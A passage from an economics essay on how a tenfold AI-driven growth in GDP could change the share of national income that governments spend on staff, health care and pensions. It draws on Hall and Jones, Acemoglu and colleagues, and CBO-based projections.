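The last term can't exceed 100%, so the state can't spend more on human staff than the whole labour share. In Brøns-Petersen's model workers receive all income, so the limit is 100% of GDP and the tax rate can climb towards it. With a smaller labour share the limit is much tighter:

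| Labour share | Staff costs if public servants earn a fifth of all pay | If they earn half | If they earn all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% of GDP | 30% | 60% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 6% | 1.2% | 3% | 6% |

The bottom row shows an economy ten times larger in which the labour share started at 60% and total wages have stayed at today's level in real terms, the lowest that Restrepo's argument allows. Total wages would then be 6% of GDP, so the pay of teachers, nurses and police officers could not exceed 6% even if every worker had one of those jobs.

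Public servants' pay also sets a minimum for the labour share, because it counts towards it. If a country spends 30% of GDP on paying human teachers and nurses, its labour share is at least 30%. A forecast therefore can't consistently assume that wages almost vanish from national income while the state spends a large share of it on human workers. It can assume heavy state spending on machines or transfers, since neither counts towards the labour share.

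Facchini and colleagues found that government spending in rich countries up to 2007 tended to be lower when labour received a smaller share of business income. Transfers showed no such link, which is consistent with staff costs being the cause. They estimate that the fall in labour's average share, from 65% in 1987 to 61% in 2007, reduced government spending by about 2.6% of GDP. Ageing populations pushed spending up by about 5% over the same period, so the reduction is hard to see in total spending.

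Many things affect wages and public spending at once, and Facchini and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to separate. They use the falling price of machinery to isolate changes in the labour share that come from technology, but new technology may also change what people want from the state. The estimate certainly can't hold for large changes in the labour share. At the same rate, a fall from 61% to 10% would cut spending by 33% of GDP, more than even Sweden spends on all its public services.

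The theory also includes an opposing effect. A smaller labour share goes with more machinery and higher private output, and if people want public services to keep pace with that output, the state has to expand. Which effect is larger depends on whether voters compare schools with what schools used to provide or with everything else they can now buy.

### Teaching as a test

Schooling is a good place to look for a change in the Baumol effect because it takes a lot of labour and AI can already explain algebra. Facchini and colleagues give one-to-one teaching as an example of labour that is itself the output, so a school can provide more only by paying for more hours, but an AI tutor could provide more teaching without those extra hours.

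How much an AI tutor would save depends on whether it replaces the teacher or works alongside her. If pupils use it while she directs the lesson, they may learn more, but the school still has to pay her. That would improve education without reducing its share of GDP. Statisticians would not record the improvement if they valued schooling by what it cost.

A large fall in cost would require machines to do nearly all the teaching. In the example of the factory worker who makes ten times as many shirts, the teacher's pay also rises tenfold. For a lesson to become ten times cheaper relative to shirts, each teacher would therefore have to give a hundred times as many lessons, which no teacher could do by using better software in a normal classroom.

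### Jobs that people keep for people

Schools might still employ teachers even if AI could teach perfectly. Schools also look after children while their parents work, and most parents would want an adult in the room. Many countries require a qualified teacher in the classroom and a human judge in court. People could therefore keep doing these jobs long after AI is able to do them.

The difference matters for the spending share because a government can only wait or pay for research when a task is beyond current AI, but it can repeal a rule, and a rising wage bill would give it a reason to. Preferences lie in between. Parents might come to trust an automated school after their neighbours' children had done well in one. Or they might become rich enough to insist on one human teacher for every five children, which would raise the share even if the cost of a teacher did not rise relative to GDP.

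Pay is also likely to differ between jobs that AI can't do and jobs that only a rule reserves for humans. If AI can't do a surgeon's work, private hospitals will compete for surgeons, and their pay will probably rise with their patients' incomes. If only a rule keeps AI from teaching, and AI has taken over office work, a school may have hundreds of applicants for each post and would not need to raise pay tenfold to fill it. Teachers' unions could still demand that increase, and a government with plenty of revenue might agree.

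Suppose teachers' pay is 3% of GDP today, and the economy grows tenfold while the number of teachers stays the same. If their pay rises in line with GDP, its share of GDP will still be 3%. If their pay only doubles, its share will fall to 0.6%, even though children get the same lessons.

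## Demand for health care as incomes rise

Health care is the strongest case for a rising spending share, because people who already own most of what they want would still pay to live longer. Demand for schooling is limited by the hours a child can spend in lessons, but demand for health care may have no such limit. Americans spent about 5% of GDP on health in 1960 and 18.0% in 2024, according to *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* from CMS, the agency that runs the main public insurance programmes. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 9.3%. These totals include private spending, which is more than half of the total in the United States, so a rise in them affects the state's share only to the extent that the state pays for it.

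### Why survival could take a growing share

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, start from a person who can spend an income $y$ on ordinary consumption $c$ or on health care $h$. Consumption makes each year of life better, while health care adds years. If $x$ is life expectancy and $u$ is how good each year is, the person wants to make

$$x(h)\,u(c),\qquad c+h=y,$$

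as large as possible. The best choice satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{\eta_h}{\eta_c},$$

where $s$ is the share of income that goes on health. Here $\eta_h$ is the percentage gain in life expectancy from 1% more medical spending, and $\eta_c$ is the percentage gain in yearly wellbeing from 1% more consumption. If $\eta_c$ falls faster than $\eta_h$ as people get richer, health takes a growing share.

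In their main case, wellbeing in a year is $u(c)=b-1/c$, where $c$ is consumption and $b$ reflects the value of being alive at all. Suppose, for illustration, that today's consumption is 1 and $b$ is 5. A year is then worth 4 today and 4.9 with ten times the consumption. Someone with 80 years to live would gain more from 20 extra years at today's standard of living (a lifetime total of 400) than from being ten times richer for the original 80 (a total of 392).

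An extra year at 95 may be worth less than one at 30. Hall and Jones show that the health share can rise even if added years bring diminishing returns, provided that a 1% longer life always raises lifetime wellbeing by a constant percentage. There could also be a limit to what medicine can do. If nobody could live past 100 however much they spent, health spending would eventually stop rising.

In their full model, Hall and Jones divide Americans into twenty age groups and estimate how medical spending affected death rates between 1950 and 2000. They assume that better medicine and higher spending together caused two-thirds of the fall in deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide. That fraction is a judgement based on the medical literature, and they also try a half.

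In most of their runs, the health share that would maximise welfare in the United States exceeds 30% by 2050, with a range from 23% to 45%. Actual spending could differ. The welfare-maximising share depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. If it loses value much more slowly than in the main case, the share gradually falls.

Health care's share of American spending has since risen roughly as Hall and Jones projected. A straight line from their 15.4% in 2000 to 30% in 2050 would have reached 22% by 2024. Health spending that year was 18% of GDP, or roughly 21% on their measure, which divides it by consumption plus government purchases (about 85% of GDP). But the rise was uneven. Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025) describes how the share seemed to have peaked in the 2010s, before official forecasters began to expect another rise. The latest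 official projection, summarised in CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, is 20.6% of GDP in 2034.

That agreement is weak evidence for the theory, since ageing, insurance and rising medical prices would also have raised the share. In the model, income triples between 2000 and 2050 and the health share doubles, so health spending per person rises about sixfold, but life expectancy rises only from 76.9 to about 81.5 years. Hall and Jones suspect that their model slows the gains in life expectancy too much. If it doesn't, voters might reasonably question paying six times as much for less than five extra years of life.

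### What oil booms did to hospital spending

Hall and Jones's theory implies an income elasticity of health spending well above one, and they invited others to look for it. In *Income and Health Spending*, Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013) did so by studying 99 local economies in the American South between 1970 and 1990, when the world oil price rose steeply and then fell. Areas with large oil reserves gained more income from a price rise than areas without, for reasons unrelated to anyone's health. If health care is a luxury, hospital spending should have risen faster than income in those areas.

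"Income and Health Spending: Evidence from Oil Price Shocks" found that health spending rose more slowly than income. Its central estimate is that a 1% rise in income raises health spending by 0.72%, with a 95% range that runs up to 1.13%. On the central estimate, the doubling of American income between 1960 and 2005 would by itself have lowered health care's share of GDP from 5% to about 4%. The share actually rose by 11 percentage points, and even at the top of the range, income growth would explain only half a point of that rise.

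In richer areas, most of the extra money went into hospital payrolls, partly because hospitals employed a larger proportion of highly qualified nurses. Hospitals there did not admit more patients or add beds. So higher incomes bought better-staffed care rather than more of it, though some of the increase may have been higher pay for the same staff.

This study is the best causal evidence available, but a tenfold rise in income is far outside the range it examined. Between 1970 and 1980, an area with one standard deviation more oil gained only 3.6% more income than an otherwise similar one, whereas a tenfold rise is a gain of 900%. The study also covers only hospitals, which account for about two-fifths of health spending, although Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that the rest responds more strongly to income.

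A more basic difficulty is that a richer county in Texas can buy existing machines but can't cause anyone to invent a new cancer drug, whereas a richer world would give drug companies more reason to look for one. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the demand that encourages invention should also make hospitals in richer areas adopt new technology sooner, but they find no clear evidence of this. They add that if health spending grows more slowly than income, inventors have more to gain in other industries.

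The first reply is only partly convincing, because the estimates for particular technologies are very imprecise. The second assumes that people's response to existing treatments shows what they would pay for treatments not yet invented. Someone ten times richer may not want ten times as many hip operations but might spend a great deal on a drug that slowed ageing.

### Why comparisons between countries give higher figures

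Within a country, people with higher incomes often spend little more on health care, and sometimes less. Insurance pays most of the bill whatever they earn, and illness lowers earnings. Between countries, the income elasticity of health spending is usually above one. A simple calculation from the income and spending figures in Acemoglu and colleagues gives an elasticity of about 2.5 for the United States from 1960 to 2005.

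Much of the difference comes from factors that accompany high national income but are not caused by individual wealth. A rich country pays its nurses more because of the Baumol effect. It also tends to have an older population and more generous insurance. New treatments appear each decade, and a calculation that compares only income and spending attributes all the spending on them to income.

New treatments are probably the largest of these forces, and insurance may be why companies keep inventing such expensive ones. A drug that costs $100,000 will sell to few patients if they must pay for it themselves, but to many if insurers pay. Once the drug exists, people have more reason to want insurance. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this cycle, rather than rising income, may explain most of the increase in health care's share of the American economy.

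Hall and Jones answer that the share has risen in almost every advanced country, even though these countries pay for care in very different ways. Charles Jones repeats the point in *Life and Growth*. But most of these countries extended insurance over the same decades, and they buy many of the same drugs and machines, so insurance could still explain the rise.

If insurance drove the rise in health spending, it has less room to raise spending further during an AI boom, because 91.8% of Americans already had cover in 2024. If Hall and Jones are right, the pressure to spend more will continue for as long as incomes grow and medicine can still add years of life.

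### Health spending in the tenfold economy

The elasticity formula gives the following results for the United States, starting from the 2024 figures of 18.0% of GDP and $15,474 per person in CMS's *NHE Fact Sheet*:

| Income elasticity of health spending | Health share after a tenfold rise in income | Spending per person, in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9% | $78,000 |
| 1.0 | 18% | $155,000 |
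| 1.13 | 24% | $209,000 |
| 1.2 | 29% | $245,000 |

An elasticity of 1.2 is arithmetically possible even after a hundredfold rise in income, since health would take 45% of GDP and spending on everything else would still be growing. But people may not find that much extra care worth buying. At today's prices, $245,000 pays for sixteen times as much care as the average American receives now, and sixteen times as many scans and operations would do most people no good.

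An elasticity of 1.2 is therefore plausible only if care becomes much more expensive relative to other goods, or if there are new treatments worth buying. Otherwise, it would probably stop being plausible well before income had risen tenfold. Hospital rooms could become more comfortable, and nurses could spend longer with each patient, but that is a weak reason to expect the sixteenfold increase in spending that this elasticity implies.

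In Hall and Jones's simple model, health's future share of income depends on how much additional medical spending still extends life. With the illustrative preferences from before ($b=5$) and today's share of 18% as the starting point, health takes 58% of income in the tenfold economy if 1% more medical spending always adds the same percentage to life expectancy. If that gain has halved by then, the share is 46%. If it has fallen to a tenth of its current size, the share is 21%.

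Estimates suggest that extra medical spending would prevent fewer deaths as fewer people die young, because further gains would have to come at older ages, where medicine achieves least. A 10% increase in medical spending cuts deaths by roughly 2.5% to 4% among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.4% among the oldest. AI could change this by finding better treatments for old age, but nobody can estimate the size of that change from twentieth-century data.

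### What AI does to the price of care

*Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (Washington Examiner, 2026) includes a projection of the Baumol effect in health care. In it, American health spending reaches 21% of GDP in 2035 if productivity in the wider economy grows by 1.8% a year, and 21.7% if it grows by 2.7%. The share is higher with faster growth because the relative price of care rises by 1.8% a year instead of 1.1%.

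The figures come from an opinion piece, whose author describes them as output from a personal model. The description matches the model in Warshawsky, Mantus and Pang (2023), *A Unified Long-Run Macroeconomic Projection of Health Care Spending, the Federal Budget*, an American Enterprise Institute working paper. That earlier paper projected that health spending would reach 31.4% of GDP in 2072, against an official projection of 28.4%, mainly because an ageing country would run short of workers, which hurts industries that need a lot of them.

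Health spending takes an extra 0.7% of GDP in the faster case, where income per person is only about 8% higher. These figures imply an income elasticity of about 1.4. If that elasticity held as far as the tenfold economy, health spending would reach nearly half of GDP. The elasticity includes the rise in medical prices, so it isn't directly comparable with one that measures demand at fixed prices.

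This whole projection depends on productivity in health care not improving. If AI raised productivity everywhere else for decades, it would probably raise it in hospitals too. The labour shortage could also turn into a surplus if displaced office workers retrained as carers.

Past experience partly supports the pessimists. Medicare's actuaries, quoted by Brookings (2016), thought health providers were "very unlikely" to match the wider economy's productivity growth over long periods. Feldman and Pretnar report that the relative price of American health services has tripled since 1948. However, *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector*, a study from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, argues that official figures probably miss improvements in treatment, so they may overstate the rise in price.

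Breast screening provides some direct evidence that AI can save labour. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which software scored each scan for risk, and most scans then needed only one radiologist. Interim results showed a 44% reduction in reading work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

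Screening quality did not suffer with AI. Among about 106,000 women, the group screened with AI had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group, with no significant rise in false alarms. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The trial's design supports only the conclusion that AI was no worse on this measure.

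AI could save even more labour. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI working alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. But reading scans is only one step in screening. If it accounts for a tenth of the cost, cutting the reading work by 44% lowers the total by 4.4%. Finding 29% more cancers also means more operations and drugs now, though catching them early may avoid costlier treatment later.

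Sweden is unlikely to dismiss the radiologists whose time AI saves. The researchers present AI as a remedy for staff shortages, so the radiologists would do other work. In the United States, hospital spending rose by 8.9% in 2024 while hospital prices rose by only 3.4%, so patients received more care or more intensive care. Where patients are waiting, a hospital that becomes more efficient will often treat more of them and spend as much as before.

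Administration is a more promising place to save money, because people don't want more of it. It accounts for about a quarter of the cost of US health programmes, according to Fortune (2026). If AI eliminated all of it, costs would fall once, by about a quarter. After that, spending would again depend on how much treatment people wanted and what it cost.

### Longer lives as a cost

A cheap treatment that extends life can still be expensive for the state. Someone who lives ten years longer draws a pension for ten more years, unless the pension age rises, and may need care for some of that time.

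*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) includes this effect in a ten-year model of the federal budget. A very large rise in productivity would cut the yearly deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. Longer lives are one of five changes that together could offset more than half of that gain. The others are a shift of income away from heavily taxed wages, more people on income support, higher interest rates and an arms race in military AI. The model doesn't cover explosive growth, and ten years is too short for longer lives to have their full effect.

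In a population of constant size, for example, people over 65 make up 19% of the total if everyone lives to 80 and 35% if everyone lives to 100. If lifespans rose by that much, a country that spends 10% of GDP on pensions and keeps each pension at the same level relative to GDP per person would end up spending almost 19%. To hold spending at 10%, it would have to raise the pension age from 65 to about 81.

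This would take decades, however. Roughly 4% of Americans over 65 die each year, so if those deaths stopped, there would be only about a third more people over 65 after nine years. In 2020, health spending was $22,356 per person over 65 and $9,154 per person of working age, according to CMS. At those relative costs, a third more older people would raise total health spending by about 12%, or roughly two percentage points of GDP if GDP stayed the same. A tenfold rise in GDP over the same nine years would matter far more.

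The cost per older person might also fall. Much medical spending comes in the last years of life, and a longer life postpones those years. If AI made it possible to keep 80-year-olds as healthy as 60-year-olds are now, care costs would fall while pension costs rose. If it only helped keep frail people alive longer, both would rise, and long-term care would be a large part of the cost because it needs so many staff.

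People would pay a great deal for better health. Hall and Jones calculate, from surveys about illness and quality of life, that a 65-year-old would give up 82% of her consumption to have the health of a 20-year-old. The price she would face depends on the treatment. Pills are usually cheap to make once their patents expire, whereas a treatment that needs constant monitoring and regular operations could take much of her income. In Hall and Jones's formula, health's share of spending depends on how much the next dollar spent on health adds to life. A cheap cure for ageing could therefore lower the share even while adding many years of life, because further spending would achieve little.

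### How much of the bill the state pays

American federal, state and local governments financed 47% of health spending in 2024, households 28% and private businesses 18%, according to CMS. Public insurance programmes paid 43%, according to CHCF's *National Health Spending* (2026). The figures differ because CMS classifies spending by who supplies the money. It counts the payroll taxes that workers pay towards Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, as household spending, and the insurance that governments buy for their own employees as public spending. The state's share of spending depends on how much governments pay out, whoever supplied the money, so the 43%, equal to 7.7% of GDP, is the closer guide to the cost of public programmes.

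Governments and compulsory insurance cover about 75% of health costs in the average OECD country, according to To Vima's *Greek households shoulder heavy health costs, OECD report says*. Since health spending there is 9.3% of GDP, the public part is 7.0% of GDP. The United States spends nearly twice as large a share of its GDP on health, but the public part is about the same share, so almost all of the difference is private spending. A country's total health spending is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the state will pay.

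If the American state kept paying 43% of health spending, public health spending in the tenfold economy would be about 4% of GDP with an elasticity of 0.7 and about 12% with an elasticity of 1.2. If it paid the OECD's 75%, the figures would be 7% and 21%. At the higher elasticity, raising the state's share from 43% to 75% would add nine percentage points, twice as much as the growth of health spending would add if the share stayed at 43%.

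The rules on who qualifies already settle part of that choice. Medicare covers nearly everyone over 65, so its share of health spending grows as the population ages. It paid 22.3% of health costs in 2023, about 11 percentage points more than in 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Health Care Coverage and Spending*, and official forecasters expect it to pay 26% of all health spending in 2034. Medicaid covers people on low incomes. If wages rose tenfold and its income limits rose only with prices, few people would still qualify. Far more would qualify if most of the new income went to owners of capital and many workers lost their jobs.

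Higher incomes also weaken one reason for public insurance. At today's prices, all the care the average American now receives would cost less than 2% of average income in the tenfold economy. Although serious illness would still be expensive for a few, most people could easily afford private insurance against it. But if a course of new life-extending therapy cost several times an ordinary person's yearly income, voters would have to decide whether public insurance should cover it or whether only the rich should have it. Limiting it to the rich would be hard to defend in most democracies.

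A government can also require everyone to buy private health insurance. The OECD counts these premiums with public health spending. Like the cost of other legal requirements, however, they may never appear in the government's budget.

Employers are the least secure source of US health funding in an AI boom. Private insurance, most of it through jobs, pays for 31% of US health spending, and workers who lose those jobs usually lose their cover. Businesses contribute about 3% of GDP in total. If the state had to take over that contribution, government spending as a share of GDP would rise by up to about 3 percentage points without anyone receiving more care.

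## Whether existing benefits and budgets grow with income

Much of the budget, including how large pensions are and who may claim them, follows rules that earlier parliaments wrote rather than new decisions each year. Some of these rules do not depend on how rich the country has become. Indexation is the rule that sets how much a benefit or budget rises each year, for example in line with prices, wages or GDP. A pension that rises only with prices buys the same goods however fast the economy grows, so explosive growth would soon make it a tiny share of GDP. This is the strongest argument for expecting the state's share of spending to fall, because that could happen without anyone voting for it.

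### Prices, wages or GDP

Suppose a benefit costs 10% of GDP, and real GDP then grows tenfold while the number of recipients stays the same. If payments rise only with prices, the benefit's real cost doesn't change, so its share of GDP falls to 1%. If payments rise with GDP per person, its share stays at 10%.

A link to wages is less simple. Let $N$ be the number of recipients, $L$ the number of workers and $w$ the average wage, and suppose each recipient gets a fraction $\rho$ of that wage. Total wages $wL$ equal the labour share $\lambda$ times GDP, $Y$, so the cost of the benefit is

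$$\frac{\rho w N}{Y}=\rho\,\lambda\,\frac{N}{L}.$$

GDP does not appear on the right-hand side, so growth alone leaves the cost at 10%. With the same numbers of workers and recipients, the cost falls only if the labour share falls:

| Rule | Labour share in the tenfold economy | Cost, from 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Payments rise with prices | any | 1% |
| Payments rise with wages | 60%, as today | 10% |
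| Payments rise with wages | 30% | 5% |
| Payments rise with wages | 6% | 1% |
| Payments rise with GDP per person | any | 10% |

If labour's share of income fell to 6% while total wages stayed at today's real level, pensions linked to wages would be no higher than pensions linked to prices.

Mass unemployment would change this result. Suppose half of all workers lost their jobs and the pay of the rest kept up with GDP per person. The labour share would halve, but the average wage of those still working would rise tenfold along with GDP per person, so a pension linked to it would still cost 10% of GDP.

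Falling prices would also make US pensions a larger share of GDP than they would otherwise be, because pensions do not fall when consumer prices do. If prices halved while real GDP rose tenfold, GDP in dollars would rise fivefold. Pensions that started at 10% of GDP and stayed the same in dollars would then cost 2% of GDP, instead of the 1% they would cost if they fell with prices.

### Social Security's two rules

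In Social Security, the US federal pension programme, a new pensioner's first benefit depends on wages across the economy, and later increases follow consumer prices. The programme costs about 5.3% of GDP, and ageing will raise that to about 6.8%, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (2026).

Because the pension follows two rules, its cost as a share of GDP depends on how fast the economy grows as well as how large it becomes. Suppose everyone draws a pension for 20 years, the same number of people retire each year, and wages keep pace with GDP. If GDP takes 116 years to rise tenfold, at 2% a year, Social Security still costs about 4.9% of GDP at the end. If the rise takes nine years, at 30% a year, the cost falls to about 1.3%, because most pensioners retired when wages were far lower.

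The fast fall would be temporary. Once growth returned to normal, new pensioners with much larger starting benefits would gradually replace the older ones, and pension costs would climb back to about 5% within 20 years. They would stay low only if wages had not kept up with GDP.

During the boom, people who retired a few years apart could receive very different benefits. A woman who retired just before the boom with a benefit of $24,000 a year would still get $24,000 in today's money nine years later, while someone with the same career who retired at that point might start on as much as $240,000. The actual gap would be smaller, because the formula uses average wages from the year a worker turns 60, and at 30% growth wages would rise more than sixfold between then and retirement at 67. For the same reason, the programme's cost would probably fall below 1.3% of GDP.

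Even in ordinary forecasts, faster growth helps Social Security's finances, because payroll taxes rise with wages at once while existing pensions do not. The trustees raised their forecasts of productivity and earnings growth over the next decade, which improved the programme's projected balance, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report*.

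### What half a point of extra growth does to US debt

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how such rules would affect the whole federal budget in an AI boom. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They then assume that productivity grows faster than the average of 1.1% a year that CBO expects. Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital together in private business outside farming.

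Their four scenarios are illustrations, and they attach no probabilities to them:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Job losses | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years, compared with the projection | Debt after 30 years, points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | −39 |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 | None | The richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
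| 3. Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 | Unemployment up 1 point, labour force participation down 1 | The richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
| 4. Capital wins | 1.0 | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 |

Debt falls further in the second scenario than in the first because the richest fifth pay a higher average rate of federal tax, about 26%, compared with 21% for all households. The third scenario gives the same figure because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up the lost output, and they leave out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. In the fourth, growth is twice as strong but debt falls no further, because the government taxes income from capital more lightly.

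Of the 39 points in the first scenario, 30 come from programme spending growing more slowly than GDP. Higher revenue contributes only two. The other seven are the net effect of a larger GDP, which shrinks old debt relative to the economy, and higher interest rates, which make that debt more expensive. If interest rates did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

Several rules limit how much spending rises with economic growth. Faster growth does not change Social Security payments to people who have already retired. CBO assumes that faster growth leaves Medicare spending per person unchanged for the first ten years but raises it in the long run. CBO makes a similar assumption for Medicaid, but fewer people qualify when incomes rise. It assumes that growth does not affect most other benefits.

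Discretionary spending, which Congress has to approve each year, includes defence, transport and research. CBO's main projection assumes it rises with inflation for ten years and then gradually shifts to growing in line with GDP. Dynan and colleagues follow this rule, under which discretionary spending falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Most of that fall would happen without an AI boom. Under ordinary growth, CBO projects a fall from 5.9% of GDP in 2026 to 4.8% in 2036 (House Budget Committee, 2026).

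A debt reduction of 30% of GDP over 30 years means that programmes cost roughly one percentage point of GDP less in an average year. GDP is about 8% higher on average over the period, so if programme spending had not responded to growth, its share of GDP would have been about one and a half points lower. The rules therefore imply an income elasticity of roughly a third. That is close to Brückner, Chong and Gradstein's short-run estimates based on oil prices, but far below most estimates from long historical series. Because the rules were written for a slower economy, they may describe spending fairly well in the first years of a boom but badly in the decades that follow.

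### What Congress has done before

Dynan and colleagues doubt their headline result for much the same reason. They say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory", because legislators have long kept several parts of the budget steady relative to GDP. Federal revenue, discretionary spending outside defence, and spending on benefits other than Social Security and the main health programmes have shown no trend as a share of GDP for six decades. Congress had to keep voting for more money in real terms to hold those spending shares steady.

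Defence fits the argument less well. Its share has been steady for only three decades, after falling substantially before that. A large fall in need, such as the one at the end of the Cold War, can evidently lower a programme's share permanently.

By law, existing Social Security pensions rise with prices, so Congress would have to change the law to make them grow faster. Much of the other spending that is projected to grow more slowly than the economy is projected that way because of a forecasting convention, as Dynan and colleagues explain in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. No law requires research or transport budgets to shrink relative to the economy over the next decade.

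CBO needs such conventions because it must project the budget under existing law without guessing what Congress will do next. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) offers a more realistic projection, which assumes that Congress will extend temporary tax cuts, as it usually does, and raise discretionary spending outside defence in line with population as well as prices. Debt then reaches 211% of GDP in 2056 instead of 175%. Even this projection holds non-defence discretionary spending at today's real level per person for ten years, so that spending still falls relative to income.

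CBO's earlier *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, which starts from 2023, estimates that an extra half a point of productivity growth would lower debt in 2053 from 181% of GDP to 137%. If Congress instead kept discretionary spending and revenue at their 30-year average shares of GDP, debt would exceed 250%, an increase larger than the reduction from faster growth.

The 1990s boom raised federal revenue by about 2.2% of GDP, but the gains disappeared within a decade, as Bove (2026) reports in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. Linden (2026) argues in *The deeper argument at the heart of the federal budget debate* that over the past 25 years policymakers cut revenue back to its historical share without doing the same for spending. In fiscal year 2026, the federal government collected just under 17% of GDP and spent about 23%.

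Linden traces the dispute to two views of what a budget is for. One is that government has a normal size and spending should stay near its historical share of GDP whatever happens. The other, which Linden prefers, is that the budget should change with circumstances such as the number of pensioners. He uses the second view to defend higher taxes in an ageing country. In the tenfold economy, though, it could equally justify a smaller share, since the same services would take far less of the country's income. Keeping the share constant, supposedly the conservative rule, would give the government ten times as much money.

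In *The Democrats Are Back and the Deficit Hawks Are Singing*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) uses the prospect of an AI boom to defend new spending on health care, childcare and education. He points out that the vast investment in data centres makes sense only if productivity surges, yet standard budget projections assume no such surge. He is largely right about the projections, since CBO adds only 0.1 percentage points a year for AI over the next decade. But a government that spends the gains on new programmes can't also use them to reduce the deficit. New spending of the kind he proposes would stop the state's share of spending from falling.

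### When the boom costs jobs

Harris and colleagues find a larger effect over a shorter period. In their most favourable case, the deficit in 2036 is about five percentage points of GDP lower than CBO projects, or about $2.2 trillion. Their five offsetting changes could cancel more than half of that reduction.

According to the figures Bove reports, higher interest costs take about $60 billion by 2036, and an arms race in military AI adds a little over $350 billion to defence spending across the decade. Both are small compared with a loss of more than $1.1 trillion a year. The most disruptive scenario also has 3 million more people of retirement age and 6 million fewer people in work. If each of these 9 million people cost the government $42,400 a year, roughly what it now spends on a retiree, the total would be about $380 billion a year.

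Together these items would add little more than 1% of GDP to spending. So at least half of the loss probably comes from lower revenue, because fewer people pay tax on wages and more income goes to lightly taxed capital. A weaker budget in this scenario doesn't imply a much larger state.

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, compared different levels of support for displaced workers in May 2026. It assumed that AI would raise productivity growth to 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, federal debt would be about 100% of GDP in 2035 if everyone who wanted work could find it, compared with 118% without the AI surge. If many people left the labour force, debt would be 108% with support of $5,500 a year for each displaced worker, the amount the government now spends per unemployed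 person, and 112% with support at the level of spending on retirees.

The figures don't really support Angelo's (2026) reading of the study, in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, as showing that AI could stop debt from rising only if the government abandoned displaced workers. Raising support by almost $37,000 per person adds about four percentage points of GDP to debt, so the first $5,500 adds well under one. Withholding all support would leave debt at about 107% of GDP, still seven points higher than with full employment. Most of the added debt comes from people not working, and generous support for them costs only about half a percent of GDP a year.

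### The same rules at 30% growth

All these projections assume growth far below explosive rates. In Dynan and colleagues' fastest scenario, GDP after 30 years is 35% higher than it would otherwise be. An economy growing at 30% a year would gain that much in about 14 months. *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) assumes that real wages will rise by 1.14% a year in the long run. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 200 years. Even the report's most optimistic assumptions put wage growth at only 1.74% a year. The report also assumes that workers' pay stays constant as a share of GDP, which AI might change.

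A rough version of these projections for explosive growth is easy to make. Suppose GDP grows tenfold in nine years, Social Security follows the simplified calculation above, and all other programmes stay at today's real level, as CBO's rules for the first decade roughly imply:

| Federal spending, % of GDP | Today | Tenfold economy, existing rules | Tenfold economy, constant shares |
|---|---|---|---|
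| Social Security | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Discretionary spending | 5.9 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Other programmes, mainly health | 8.5 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| Total without interest | 19.7 | 2.8 | 19.7 |

Under CBO's existing rules, programme spending would fall to about 3% of GDP, whereas it would stay near 20% if Congress acted as it has in the past. CBO never designed its rules for such growth, and the results would be even stranger after the first decade. Spending on most programmes would then start to grow with GDP again, which would keep them at their new, tiny shares of GDP indefinitely.

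Congress would be very unlikely to leave taxes and spending rules unchanged. If revenue stayed at 17% of GDP, the government would have a surplus of about 14% of GDP before interest. Existing tax rules would push revenue's share of GDP higher, because the income thresholds for higher rates rise only with prices. A worker who now earns $60,000 would earn $600,000 if her pay kept up with GDP, and most of that would fall into brackets that only the well-paid reach today. A shift of income towards capital would push revenue's share down. Japan used its boom to cut taxes every year, and Guyana raised spending as fast as its economy grew. Either response would use up the surplus, but only raising spending would keep the spending share from falling.

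### Absolute and relative need

How long legislators would leave price-linked benefits alone depends on whether they see need as absolute or relative. On the absolute view, the state should make sure everyone has enough food, shelter and medical care, so a pension is still adequate if it buys what it bought last year. Dynan and colleagues add that many retirees own shares and would gain from an AI boom anyway. On the relative view, people are poor if they have much less than those around them, so a pension that buys the same amount while other incomes rise tenfold would leave those who depend on it poor.

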